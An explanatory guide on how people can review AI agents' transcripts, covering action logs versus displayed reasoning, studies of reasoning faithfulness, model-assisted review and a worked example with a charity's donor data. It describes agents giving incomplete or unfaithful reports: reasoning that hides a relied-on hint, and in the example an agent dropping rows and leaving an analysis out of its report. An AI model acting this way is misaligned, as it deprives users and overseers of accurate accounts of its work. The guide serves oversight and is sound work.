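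Every task contained a fault, which makes the 65% harder to interpret. Someone who rejected everything would have scored 100%, and the study couldn't measure how often the diagram makes people suspicious of good work. The researchers had also refined Trace2Flow on these same tasks, so its diagrams may be less accurate for new ones. They don't report how long participants spent reviewing.

Even so, the result is evidence against the claim that people must be present for every decision. It makes sense to pause an agent before choices that are hard or impossible to reverse, and to review the others afterwards. A person can review finished work when it suits them, without waiting for the next pause.

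The four studies left many kinds of work untested. Participants did short, assigned tasks and had little to lose. None of them supervised a run of several hours, changed a large existing program, or let an agent send messages or spend their own money. The studies also didn't compare selective displays with the simplest alternative, hiding the steps and opening the full transcript only when something looks wrong.

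### The action log and the model's reasoning

A transcript contains an action log, which the software records, and displayed reasoning, which the model writes and the user may see only as a summary. These two kinds of evidence are easy to confuse on screen.

Suppose the model writes in its reasoning, "I'll run the full set of tests before finishing." This only states an intention, and only the log shows whether the model ran the tests.

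A model's reasoning may also misstate why it gave an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models test questions with hints about the answers added. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. These models are old now, and they were answering questions rather than working as agents. But later models aren't necessarily easier to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

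Fernandes and colleagues (2026), cited by Pu and colleagues, found that reading long reasoning text could worsen people's performance and leave them with a poor sense of how well they had done.

The model's reasoning is still worth searching because it can show a decision that might otherwise take an hour to notice, such as a plan to assume a value for a missing price. But if the reasoning mentions no assumptions, that is only weak evidence that the agent made none. It is best to use the reasoning to find a step to check and the log to establish what happened there.

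Some displays avoid the model's explanations. *Visible Reasoning* (Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues at Amazon Web Services, 2026) presents one that ranks the sources an agent consulted. It compares the text that each tool returned with the final answer and with the model's intermediate writing. Similarity to the answer normally counts for 40% of the score. In a demonstration with invented data, an agent giving career advice recommended policy work to a mathematics student, and the display ranked the student's social media profile first. After the user excluded the profile and ran the agent again, it recommended data science.

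The second run is the more convincing evidence. Anbalagan and colleagues point out that the scores measure similarity, not cause. Of 50 people who tried the system, 92% found the ranking helpful, but this reflects their opinion of the display and doesn't show whether they made better decisions. The method is also poorly suited to side effects. A command that deletes a database may return no text, which leaves little to compare with the final answer.

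### Letting another model read the transcript

A second model can read in minutes a transcript that would take a person an afternoon. Sidecar and Claude Code's "You should know" add-on already do this during a run. For a finished session, the user can give a fresh model the original request and the saved transcript, and ask for a list of deletions, messages sent, failed checks and choices the request didn't cover. The model should quote the command and result behind each item, so that the user can search for them in the transcript and check the item.

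Having a model review the steps can replace most of the reading, but it will miss some problems. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra missed about two in five unfaithful claims in agents' reports when simply asked to look for them. The user can dismiss a false alarm in a minute if it comes with a quotation, but a missed problem gives them no reason to look further. A review that finds no problems should therefore lower the user's estimate of the risk, but not to zero.

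A text search is more dependable than a model for finding anything with a predictable name. A search for "delete" will find every occurrence of the word, while a model may miss one. The model is more useful for problems that have no fixed wording, such as an agent that gave up on an approach and used an easier one without saying so.

The user still has to do some of the review. The reviewing model can't account for facts missing from the transcript, such as where the teacher's pupils live, or determine from the transcript alone whether the website still works this morning. It can report that the agent deleted 300 files, but someone responsible for them has to decide whether that matters.

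A review after the session also comes too late to prevent a side effect. Companies run monitors that can stop an agent while it is working, but these don't replace limits on what the agent can access.

### Signs that call for opening the steps

Someone who works in focus mode can wait for a reason to open the transcript. The table lists signs that are visible without it.

| Sign | What to look for first |
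|---|---|
| A surprising number, or one that seems too good | The step that produced it, and any data the agent left out |
| A report without the evidence the user asked for | The check, and whether it ran after the last change |
| Far more tool calls or time than the job should need | Repeated errors, and what the agent did to get past them |
| Changes to files or tests that the user didn't mention | The steps just before those changes |
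| Several refusals by auto mode | What the agent tried next |
| Something missing or altered outside the work | Commands that delete, move, overwrite or send |

Whatever the sign of trouble, the first minute is worth spending on steps that can't be undone, because the damage may still be growing. In a coding session, useful search terms include `rm`, "delete", "drop", "push", "upload" and the names of any services that send messages. These searches can miss steps, since a script can delete files without any of these terms appearing in the command that starts it.

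After that, the user can read forward from the agent's last edit. This part of the transcript is usually short, and it shows whether the agent checked the version it handed over. The user can then look for errors that were not followed by a successful retry. It is best to review the agent's choices last, because they take the most thought.

Some faulty sessions show no sign, and only random checks can find those. The user should choose which sessions to check before reading their reports, for example by opening every session that started at a minute ending in 7, which is about one in ten. Choosing the ones that look odd would reveal nothing about those that look fine. Reading one session in ten will miss most individual faults, as the earlier calculation showed. But when the user does find one, they can ask what would have revealed it and add that to the list of signs.

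### Opening one session

In the earlier example, a charity asks an agent whether donors who received a phone call gave more. The user works in focus mode. The final report arrives after ten minutes. In it, donors who received a call gave an average of $56 and the others $50, a difference of 12%, "based on 1,860 donors after cleaning the data". The summary line shows 34 tool calls.

The user knows that the file lists 2,300 donors, 1,150 in each group, so 440 are missing, which is a reason to open the transcript.

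A search for commands that delete or overwrite files shows that the agent saved its cleaned data under a new name. The original file is intact, and nothing left the computer. This check takes a minute and lets the user look into the rest without hurrying.

Next, the user searches for "drop", a common command for removing rows from a table. The log shows that the agent removed every donor with a blank in the gift column: 290 who had received a call and 150 who hadn't. In the reasoning displayed just above the command, the agent justifies the removal by saying that the blanks are probably data-entry errors.

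In this charity's records, however, a blank means that the person gave nothing. The agent couldn't have known this from the file. The user asks it to count the blanks as zero and run the comparison again:

| | Received a call | No call |
|---|---|---|
| Donors who gave | 860 | 1,000 |
| Average among those who gave | $56 | $50 |
| All donors | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| Average among all donors | $41.88 | $43.48 |

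Donors who received a call now appear to have given about 4% less.

The user then gives the request and the transcript to a fresh model and asks what other choices the agent made. The model finds that the agent also compared the groups without the two largest gifts, got a difference of 9%, and left this out of its report. The model also lists the removal of the blanks, but describes it as routine cleaning, because nothing in the request or transcript shows that removing them was wrong.

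Neither average shows whether the calls worked. A colleague remembers that volunteers called people who hadn't given for a while, so the two groups differed from the start. This isn't in the transcript because nobody had told the agent. To find out whether calls work, the charity would need to choose at random whom to call next time.

Before closing the session, the user writes what a blank means into the project's instructions and searches the saved transcripts of earlier analyses for the same "drop" command. Two of those analyses used it, and the charity has already included the result of one in its annual report.
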